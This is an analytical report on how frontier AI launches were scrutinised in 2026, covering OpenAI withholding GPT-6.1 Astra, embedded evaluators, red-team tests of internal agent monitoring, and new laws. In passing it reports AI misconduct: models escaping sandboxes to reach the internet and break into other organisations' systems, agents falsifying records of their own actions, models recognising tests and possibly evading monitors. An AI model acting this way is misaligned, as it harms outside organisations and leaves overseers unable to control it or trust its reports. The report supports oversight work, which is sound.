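Before the decision, on 20 September, a different OpenAI model had got around its internet restrictions during training. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company then paused training and other tool-using work with its most capable models. It resumed training only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior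 Release* (2026).

OpenAI's capability thresholds cover what a model can do, not how truthfully it describes its own work, so the decision seems to have rested more on managers' judgement than on a published threshold. No outside evaluator is publicly known to have taken part. UK AISI's account of GPT-6 Astra appeared on the same day and concerned a similar fault, but OpenAI had known the main findings since before the September launch, so the shared date does not suggest that one caused the other.

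A cancelled model also leaves less evidence than a released one. OpenAI had no product to document, so the only public information is a few remarks by Jain. The company deserves credit for cancelling the model, but outsiders cannot judge how serious the problems were or whether the same standard would have stopped earlier models.

After GPT-6 Astra's launch, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it on some programming tests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon cost less than Astra and passed it on a general index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). On 17 November, OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 62 on that index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon and about 57 for the original Astra. OpenAI had therefore spent part of the autumn behind both rivals while raising money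 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

Even so, OpenAI lost little by withholding GPT-6.1. The replacement arrived between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned release, depending on the October date OpenAI had intended. The critique of the Astra system card claimed in September that GPT-6.1 could be trained largely within a week. If that is roughly right, a developer can skip a version and soon have another. A company would find it much harder to abandon a model that took a year to train.

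OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to hold the model back. A business that gives work to an AI agent will notice if the agent exceeds its instructions or falsely claims to have finished. Buyers can see this kind of safety and will pay for it, as in the Armstrong model with safety-conscious customers. They are much less able to see whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so the decision on GPT-6.1 is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a danger that its customers never encounter.

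The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more dangerous in at least one respect. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is OpenAI's first public model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. The original Astra had been below that level eleven weeks earlier. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. The company was still competing with other developers after the pause. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, opens with the quality of the model's work, its price and its lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional tasks.

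### How well the launches fit the critique

| Model | Safety report | Known outside testing | What happened to the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 days after launch | More than three weeks, by unnamed groups | Went ahead before the report was ready |
| Grok 4 | 42 days after launch | More than five weeks, by the company's own account | Went ahead without a report |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | At launch | Three working days for UK AISI, a week for CAISI; no formal assessment by Apollo | Same day as a rival |
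| GPT-5.3-Codex | At launch | No length in miclchen's list | Same day as a rival |
| GPT-6 Astra | At launch | Three days for Apollo; limited time for UK AISI | Delayed, with cyber features restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None | None known | Withheld |

Google and xAI claimed weeks of outside testing but published their safety reports late, while Anthropic and OpenAI published on time and admitted that some evaluators had only a few days. Anthropic therefore ranks far above xAI on publication date but below it on reported testing time. The short testing periods at Anthropic and OpenAI are also better established than the long ones at Google and xAI, because others can check a company's claim when it names the evaluator.

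Opus 4.6 is the best example of scrutiny cut short. An expert evaluator said it needed more time, and the developer launched on the same day as its closest competitor. Even in this case, there is no evidence that the competitor affected the launch date. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 support a claim about late disclosure, and GPT-5.3-Codex provides very little evidence either way.

Between August and November, OpenAI delayed one model, sold it with restricted features and withheld the next, while Anthropic and Google were releasing competing products. This counts against the strong version of the critique, that no developer in a close race will slow down. But the Hugging Face break-in had changed OpenAI's incentives, because another accident would have brought more legal trouble and government pressure, and might have frightened away customers and investors. In the race models, a penalty for causing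 harm makes a company more careful even if its rivals are just as close, so competition could still have a strong effect the rest of the time.

It is less clear that an incident is necessary or sufficient for a slowdown. xAI launched Grok 4 a day after a public scandal over offensive posts, though that was much less serious than a break-in at another company. Anthropic says no security incident prompted its six-week postponement of training in November. The slowdowns also improved internal safeguards more than outside examination, since the evaluators of GPT-6 Astra still had very short deadlines.

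### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

All six models are well known because something unusual happened, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often developers cut corners at launch.

The distortion can be large. Suppose developers launch 100 models and cut scrutiny short for 10 of them. Reporters cover 5 of those 10, and 3 of the other 90 for other reasons. Someone who studies only the covered launches will find that scrutiny was cut short in 5 out of 8, or 63%, when the true rate is 10%.

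The selection can also hide careful behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra became news because a newspaper found out that OpenAI had cancelled its planned release. If a company quietly gives evaluators two more weeks before it has announced a release date, nobody outside the company will hear of it. Correcting for both biases is impossible because nobody knows how many rushed launches or quiet delays have escaped notice.

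The cases are not independent either. Three of the six models are OpenAI's, and the same managers decided on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra in the same few months, under the same public pressure, so those two decisions are closer to one observation than to two.

A single case can disprove a claim about all cases. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can withhold a model while its rivals are close, and Opus 4.6 shows that a developer will launch without an assessment when an evaluator thinks it cannot responsibly give one. To learn how often either happens, researchers would have to choose which launches to study before knowing how they went, for example by taking every flagship model from five developers over two years. They would also need the planned launch dates, which developers rarely publish.

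## Evaluators working inside the companies

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests that no outsider is known to have seen. Embedded evaluators could see such results because they work inside a developer, with much the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. By autumn 2026 the heads of several frontier developers had backed this arrangement, and Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to let evaluators in.

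### What a test just before launch misses

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final checkpoint of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough:

- Some of the worst dangers may arise during internal deployment, long before launch. For example, a model might run copies of itself without permission inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor.
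- Many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers all of its internal uses and how staff respond to a warning.
- Models increasingly recognise tests, the problem that limited Apollo's own work on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

Apollo has an interest in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the Hugging Face break-in supports the argument, since no pre-launch test, however long, would have covered a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

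Outsiders can't make up for this by asking the company for figures. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but its monitors of written reasoning did not run on the cyber tests that led to the break-in, as Charnock and colleagues point out in their paper on embedded assessments. An evaluator with access to the monitoring system itself might have noticed the gap.

Embedding evaluators could also keep a hurried launch from cutting their work so short. An ordinary evaluator starts work when the developer hands over a checkpoint, so a late checkpoint or an early launch date shortens the test. An embedded evaluator already knows the systems, has signed the contracts and can follow a model through training. The developer can still launch before the evaluator has finished, but it can no longer confine all the testing to the last few days before launch.

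Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The AI versions are much newer, and the first ones were small.

### The first trials

METR and Redwood Research have published accounts of three exercises. Two of them took place at OpenAI during the same summer and are easy to confuse.

| | Monitoring test at Anthropic | Break-in inquiry at OpenAI | Monitoring test at OpenAI |
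|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks, reported in March 2026 | Six days on site, July and August 2026 | 21 July to 11 August 2026 |
| Evaluators | One person from METR | METR and Redwood Research | One person from each organisation |
| Purpose | Attack some of the systems that monitor and restrict Anthropic's own AI agents | Find out how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face break-in | Estimate how much agent activity OpenAI monitors, and whether agents could evade the monitoring |
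| Access | Relevant internal systems and information, with staff on hand to answer questions | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries | Source code, monitor settings, internal documents, and interviews with about a dozen staff |
| Main limits | Covered only part of the monitoring | No queries to the model involved and no direct access to infrastructure data | Covered only the system as it stood on 21 July |

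At Anthropic, the evaluator found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had since fixed some of them, and that none seriously undermined the main claims in the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought one flaw would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is direct evidence for the value of inside access. But Charnock and colleagues note that METR does not mention any check of what happens after a monitor raises an alarm.

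The break-in inquiry was harder. METR and Redwood had planned two days on site but needed six. They had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and found that agents had falsified records of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed.

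The second exercise at OpenAI also found new weaknesses. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a 61-page report that the evaluators gave to the company's researchers and security staff. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

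These trials show that one or two skilled outsiders can find weaknesses in a few weeks that a company's own staff have missed. Nobody gave a second team remote access to the same systems for comparison, so it is unclear how much the outsiders' success depended on working inside the companies. Both developers agreed to take part, so the results are weak evidence of what evaluators would find at a less willing company.

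### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, he wanted every frontier developer to give them "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess the alignment of its models.

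Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to match this. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft voiced general support. Nadella also warned that a handful of organisations should not control the oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedding links to a statement by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as another call for outside evaluators. Of the five executives, only Amodei and Altman are known to have made a definite commitment for their own companies.

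### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic was the first to act. Six days after the pledge, it named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

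Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees got company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. It can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

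METR is also allowed to say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Few of Anthropic's evaluators have this freedom. The company sorts them into three tiers, and in October METR was the only one in the top tier. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

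OpenAI signed its agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. thezvi quotes the main terms:

- Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether training rewarded models for covertly working against their developers, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would give it away. It plans two public reports.
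- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. It sets its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

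Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro.

Under one unusually restrictive term, Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps unverified rumors out of published findings. But employees are most useful to an evaluator when they reveal something the documents leave out, and that is the hardest information to establish from another source.

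No embedded team seems to have published a report under the September pledges by early December. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. These continue a series of outside reviews that began before the embedding, so they are not clear evidence of what the embedded team has found. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft do not appear to have named any embedded evaluators.

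### Whether rivalry made the companies more open

Altman's same-day reply looks like the "race to the top" that Amodei describes. No law required either company to let evaluators in, and OpenAI would have looked less careful than its closest competitor if it had said nothing.

But both companies were under other pressures that could have led to the same pledges. Each had recently disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it had signed in September with five other companies. As thezvi points out, OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. California sued OpenAI the same week, according to ITPro.

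The terms the companies signed are better evidence of how competition affects access than their pledges are. If OpenAI were competing with Anthropic on openness, it should have offered evaluators at least as much access. OpenAI took 65 days to sign its agreements, while METR's team was inside Anthropic after 33. OpenAI gives evaluators "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs, which is narrower than employee-like access. thezvi welcomes the agreements but concludes they fall short of Altman's promise. Rivalry may therefore have affected what OpenAI promised more than what it signed, perhaps because far more people read a chief executive's post than an evaluator's contract. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the gap may narrow.

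Amodei's pledge is a better test of the critics' claim than Altman's. When two rivals both spend staff time on evaluators, neither falls behind the other, but a company that commits alone doesn't know whether its competitors will follow. Anthropic committed alone during a close race, which counts against the idea that competition always makes companies more closed. But the pledge also brought it good publicity while it was preparing to sell shares.

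The evidence for a race to the top would be stronger if a developer with no recent incident or lawsuit adopted METR's terms after losing recruits or customers to Anthropic, because rivalry would then be the most likely cause.

### Seven choices in designing an assessment

Two companies can both claim to have embedded evaluators and mean very different things. Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, divide the design of an assessment into seven choices:

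| Choice | A weak version | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One narrow system | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and model alignment |
| Information | Selected documents | The same systems, staff and documents as the company's own risk assessors, with reasons for any refusal |
| Duration | A short, fixed visit | Continuous |
| Timing | Whenever the developer chooses | Continuous, with targeted inquiries after serious incidents or major changes |
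| Terms | Settled during the work | Access, security, independence and legal protection agreed in advance |
| Publication | Nothing, or a statement that a review took place | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions |
| Escalation | No procedure | A named senior employee, then the board for serious or unresolved problems |

They favour continuous work because monitoring systems change constantly, so a finding can soon be out of date. Apollo's four months at OpenAI would cover about two major releases at the company's recent pace, but nobody would be there to check the third unless OpenAI extended the agreement.

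Escalation determines whether a finding has any influence. Charnock and colleagues want the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt and report its progress. They also want evaluators eventually to take the most serious unresolved problems to a government body. A company could do everything Charnock and colleagues propose and still release a model over an evaluator's objections, though the public would be more likely to find out.

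The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which more than 100 people signed, sets minimum conditions instead of a menu. Besides independence from the developer, the signatories ask for:

- several evaluation organisations with different expertise, free to say where they disagree with one another or with the company;
- public information on methods, findings and access, with redactions only for a limited time;
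- direct contact with the company's board;
- protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering report;
- access equal to that of senior employees who do similar work, including private conversations with staff.

The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and leaders and staff of evaluation organisations that would get work from such a system. Some signatories therefore have a stake in companies embedding more evaluators, though not in any particular finding.

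The lists differ in how much control they leave to the developer. Charnock and colleagues mention an exit clause, which would let a developer withdraw before findings are published, as one way to ease companies' fears about their reputation. A company could use the clause to suppress the most important report. The Forum's conditions on publication would rule this out.

### How one weak choice can undo the others

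Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is strong on several of the seven choices. The evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, watch models during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to staff. The planned investment runs for five years.

The weakness of this arrangement is that Accenture lacks independence. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that it and Accenture were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Accenture therefore earns money by helping businesses adopt the product that its evaluators are to examine. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation directly. The Forum's letter, released the same day as the evaluation deal, rules out such business ties.

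If Accenture's team found a serious gap in Anthropic's monitoring, it would have to decide whether to call it "critical" or "an area for improvement". The harsher wording could put off customers Accenture's consultants are selling Claude to. If the report were mild, readers could not tell whether the problem was minor or Accenture was protecting its business. The New York garages that sold repairs had a similar conflict of interest.

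The arrangement's other strengths do not make up for this, and deep access makes it worse. Outsiders can try to repeat an API test after a model launches, but they cannot repeat an examination of a company's internal systems, so readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement. A long engagement gives the evaluator more time to learn, but it also means the evaluator has more income to lose.

Accenture's conflict of interest does not show that its findings will be biased. A large consulting firm has a reputation to protect, and METR can check some of the same systems without taking Anthropic's money. Anthropic says that evaluators' funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. That would end the direct payments, but Accenture would still have its Claude business. The press releases that Accenture sent to NPR did not address the conflict.

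### Access without good evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states one of the main objections to embedding evaluators. An evaluator can work inside a company, read everything and still have no reliable way to measure what matters. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

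In the break-in inquiry at OpenAI, the gaps in the records of what agents did were not random. They came from restarts and from runs that ended early. If records missed a random 10% of what agents did, a single bad episode would have a 10% chance of leaving no trace, and two unrelated episodes would have a 1% chance of both going unrecorded. But if misbehaviour is more common around restarts and early endings, the records could miss far more than 10% of it. An evaluator who found nothing in them could not safely conclude that nothing had happened.

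Access helps evaluators find out how good the evidence is. METR and Redwood could report the missing records because they had seen the transcripts and could ask how OpenAI had compiled them. It also helps if evaluators say beforehand what would prove a claim wrong. One claim Apollo is assessing, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, suits this approach because a single clear case would refute it. If no such case turned up, the strength of that evidence would depend on how good the records and the search were.

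### Dependence on the host

Embedded evaluators rely on the developer for laptops, desks and answers to their questions, and they will need its goodwill when the arrangement ends. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it said in a disclosure quoted by NPR that access to unreleased models and free computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with them. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of its evaluators have close personal relationships with people at the companies. David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, is among the critics who doubt that METR is independent, pointing to its links with people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it.

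Some of these ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Publicly disclosing the ties and adding a second evaluator with different ones would be a more realistic way to reduce the danger than searching for experts with no connections.

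The developer's bargaining power is a harder problem. Before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days for testing, a quarter of the 20 the Forum uses as a yardstick. SecureBio narrowed its tests to fit, but then got only four days. Embedding evaluators in the company doesn't remove this power, so METR's right to publish without approval protects its current findings better than its future access.

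Embedding may also leave fewer evaluators for ordinary tests. The six METR employees at Anthropic would be 12% to 29% of METR's evaluators, and Apollo's team at OpenAI would be 30% to 40% of Apollo's, based on staff estimates that Brundage and colleagues gave in January 2026. Both organisations may have hired since. Charnock and colleagues expect demand for embedded work to increase the supply of evaluators over time, but other developers could find it harder to get a pre-launch test in the meantime.

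### When the tests themselves do harm

A test of hacking ability can hurt people outside the company if the model escapes the test environment. Besides the OpenAI break-in, Charnock and colleagues list two other cases from 2026. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models that were supposed to be isolated reached the internet and entered the production systems of three organisations. One of Meta's models compromised another company's systems in a similar way.

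Charnock and colleagues describe the Anthropic incidents as part of the company's own testing, so they don't show that outsiders are more careless than staff. But each additional team that runs such tests creates another environment that someone can set up wrongly. Working inside the company doesn't automatically solve this, because an evaluator who uses the developer's test environment inherits its faults.

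It is sensible to check the isolation before running the dangerous tests. Charnock and colleagues include isolation measures in the scope they recommend. An evaluator with only a few days before launch will be tempted to skip the check, so a rushed test may be more dangerous as well as less informative.

### Secrets and security

Reuters reported that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. To help companies and evaluators weigh such dangers, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew up an access–risk matrix for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank. One side lists six types of access, from ordinary queries to a model's internals, its training data and the computers it runs on. The other lists seven security risks:

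- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- stolen login credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

Each combination gets a severity rating, which points to suitable protections. A developer can then ask which protection would make a given kind of access acceptable, instead of treating all deep access as too dangerous. The ratings are expert judgements rather than measured frequencies. They came from three workshops and other consultations with a total of 39 experts, including people from frontier developers and evaluation organisations. Google supported the project.

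Deeper access through on-site work can reduce some of these risks and increase others. In the second exercise at OpenAI, staff accompanied the evaluators, who used company devices that never left the premises. This arrangement makes stolen credentials and leftover access less likely than when outsiders connect over the internet, but it makes accidental exposure more likely.

Some evaluators work for several developers, and no device policy can stop them from remembering what they learned. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Accenture plans to work with other developers as well as Anthropic, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor, like the one-year restriction on some senior American bank examiners. They note that a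 developer's own employees may be able to join a rival directly, so an evaluator under such a rule could pose less risk than an employee.

Legal risk is harder to limit. A US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could also demand an embedded evaluator's notes. While embedding is voluntary, only the companies that let evaluators in take this risk, which gives their more secretive rivals an advantage.

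## Agreements and laws that apply to rivals alike

When outside scrutiny is voluntary, a developer that accepts it bears costs that its rivals can avoid. A rule that imposed the same costs on every rival would remove this disadvantage. Suppose two developers are ready to launch, and each would give evaluators four weeks if it knew the other would too. Neither wants to wait alone, because it might lose customers to the other. If a law makes both wait, each still loses four weeks of sales of its new model, but neither loses customers to the other.

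A common rule would help test the critics' claim. If fear of rivals is the main reason for short testing windows, the rule should lengthen them, especially when several launches fall close together, and companies should have little reason to seek exemptions. If companies worry more about secrecy or lawsuits, they would resist the rule even if it covered all their rivals. If there are too few evaluators, windows would stay short even with the rule in place.

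If testing periods grew longer after a new law, that would not prove that rivalry had kept them short, because a large enough fine would lengthen testing whatever the cause. If they stayed short, that would be better evidence that rivalry was not the cause, but only if the rule covered every close competitor, required time and access for testing before launch, and was strictly enforced. No current rule meets all of these conditions.

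### What the laws require

| Instrument | Who it covers | Start | Duty | Outside tests before launch? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | Duties from August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | No, the developer may do the tests itself | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
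| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | July 2025 | Use independent external evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or a search finds nobody qualified | Yes, with those exceptions | None of its own; the Act's fines cover the underlying duties |
| California SB 53 | Developers of very large models with yearly revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and a report by launch day that covers the part outsiders played | No, report only | $1 million per violation |
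| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | No, report only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | 2028 | Undergo a yearly audit by competent, financially independent auditors | No, audit only | Not checked |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that want official status as verifiers | 2028 | Show expertise, independence and documented methods | No, developers need not hire them | Not checked |
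| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | 2029 | Register with the state | No, registration only | Not checked |

Where the table says "Not checked", the law may still set a penalty. The last three rows are based on the summary of American laws in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, not the statutes themselves.

Only the EU Code calls for outside testing before launch, and companies can decline to sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the duty to use outside evaluators. Meta refused, and no leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act, but it can propose its own way of doing so. Meta could therefore save time that OpenAI has promised to spend on outside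 testing, leaving OpenAI with the disadvantage that a common rule is supposed to remove.

SB 53 is more uniform but requires less. A developer could comply with its provision on outside evaluators by truthfully reporting that none took part. The law also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries cover a danger that pre-launch tests miss, but the developers still make the assessments themselves.

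Illinois requires every large developer to have a yearly audit, which is not tied to launch dates. If a developer releases a major model every two months, as OpenAI did for much of 2026, one audit would cover about six releases, most of them already on sale. The auditor could find a weak procedure but would usually be too late to stop a particular model from launching. But because the audit doesn't delay launches, a developer in close competition with others has less reason to cut it short.

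The penalties also differ in how much they could influence a company's decision. The smallest company covered by SB 53 earns about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue. The EU's 3% fine is about eleven days' revenue. Suppose that waiting 20 working days, or 28 calendar days, costs a developer only a tenth of its revenue over that time, because its older models keep selling. The wait then costs 2.8 days' revenue. The EU fine would therefore deter a purely self-interested company only if the chance of paying it were above about one in four. That chance is hard to estimate, partly because the Code gives 20 days only as an example.

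### Changes since the laws passed

The clearest change is in the timing of safety reports. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, after Google and xAI had each published a model card weeks late. In November, before the law took effect, both companies published cards alongside their new models. The law may have prompted this, but so may public criticism of the earlier delays. Publishing on time takes little effort once the tests are finished, so the change does not show whether a common rule would also give evaluators more time.

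There is less evidence on testing time. SecureBio had six working days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, before the European Commission could fine developers like OpenAI. It had four working days with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched a month after the Commission gained that power on 2 August. Apollo Research had three days with Astra. If the threat of fines had a strong and immediate effect, OpenAI, which has signed the Code, should have given these testers closer to 20 working days with Astra.

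This comparison covers two launches, and OpenAI had the same duties under the Act for both. Only the enforcement powers had changed. Astra also launched after the Hugging Face break-in, which disrupted OpenAI's plans. Testing windows from the autumn launches by Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would make a fairer comparison. It is too early to judge the Commission's powers by penalties, because the powers began four months ago and an investigation could easily take longer than that. New York's law has not taken effect, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away.

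SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this law when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cyber ability, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguously worded and required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. No official ruling on the complaint is publicly known.

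The complaint shows a weakness in holding companies to their own policies, although it did not concern outside testing. A developer that fears penalties has a reason to promise less, because precise promises are easier to break than vague ones. Large developers in California all face the same law, but their duties under it can differ because each writes its own policy.

Developers may also oppose a rule that applies to their rivals. xAI sued to overturn Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and the US Department of Justice intervened in the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The law does not cover pre-launch testing, so the lawsuit is only weak evidence of how xAI would respond to a testing requirement. But it shows that companies can object to regulation even when their rivals must also comply.

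### Testing agreements with the US government

CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST.

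The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, which is deeper access than many private evaluators get. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Those evaluations came before the new agreements, so they are not evidence of what the agreements achieved.

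Five competing developers have agreed to let CAISI test their models. Meta is not among them, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the agreements as covering every major American frontier developer. The article also notes that participation is voluntary and that CAISI has no permanent legal standing. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing time, no duty to publish results and no power to delay a launch. Outsiders cannot tell whether each developer gives CAISI the same amount of time for testing.

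In June, President Trump signed an executive order that comes closer to setting a common review window. It asks developers to submit certain models to federal agencies 30 days before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 working days, so a developer that complied could meet the yardstick in the EU Code. But the review is voluntary, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-clearance of models.

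An earlier draft would have required 90 days of testing, according to The Next Web. Trump withdrew the draft in May over concerns that it would harm American competitiveness. Concern about foreign rivals therefore seems to have weakened a rule meant to apply to all the American companies.

The administration finished the voluntary framework in August. It concentrates on hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). More than a month later, the White House had still not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A developer deciding whether to give the government 30 days would want to know whether its competitors were doing the same, and an unpublished framework makes that harder to check.

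### One examiner at the expense of another

Government testing can also displace other outside testing. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. The administration cited security. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

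Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying it was available only to certain American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, as its director told a parliamentary committee in a letter quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

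In this case a developer kept an outside examiner away from a model, and the known explanation is a government's security policy, not a competitor's launch. If UK AISI must wait for an American review and the launch date does not move, any extra time CAISI takes reduces the time UK AISI has for testing. UK AISI publishes more about its results than CAISI does, so the public may learn less even if total testing time stays the same.

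### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies promised four things, in wording reproduced by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*:

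- internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed

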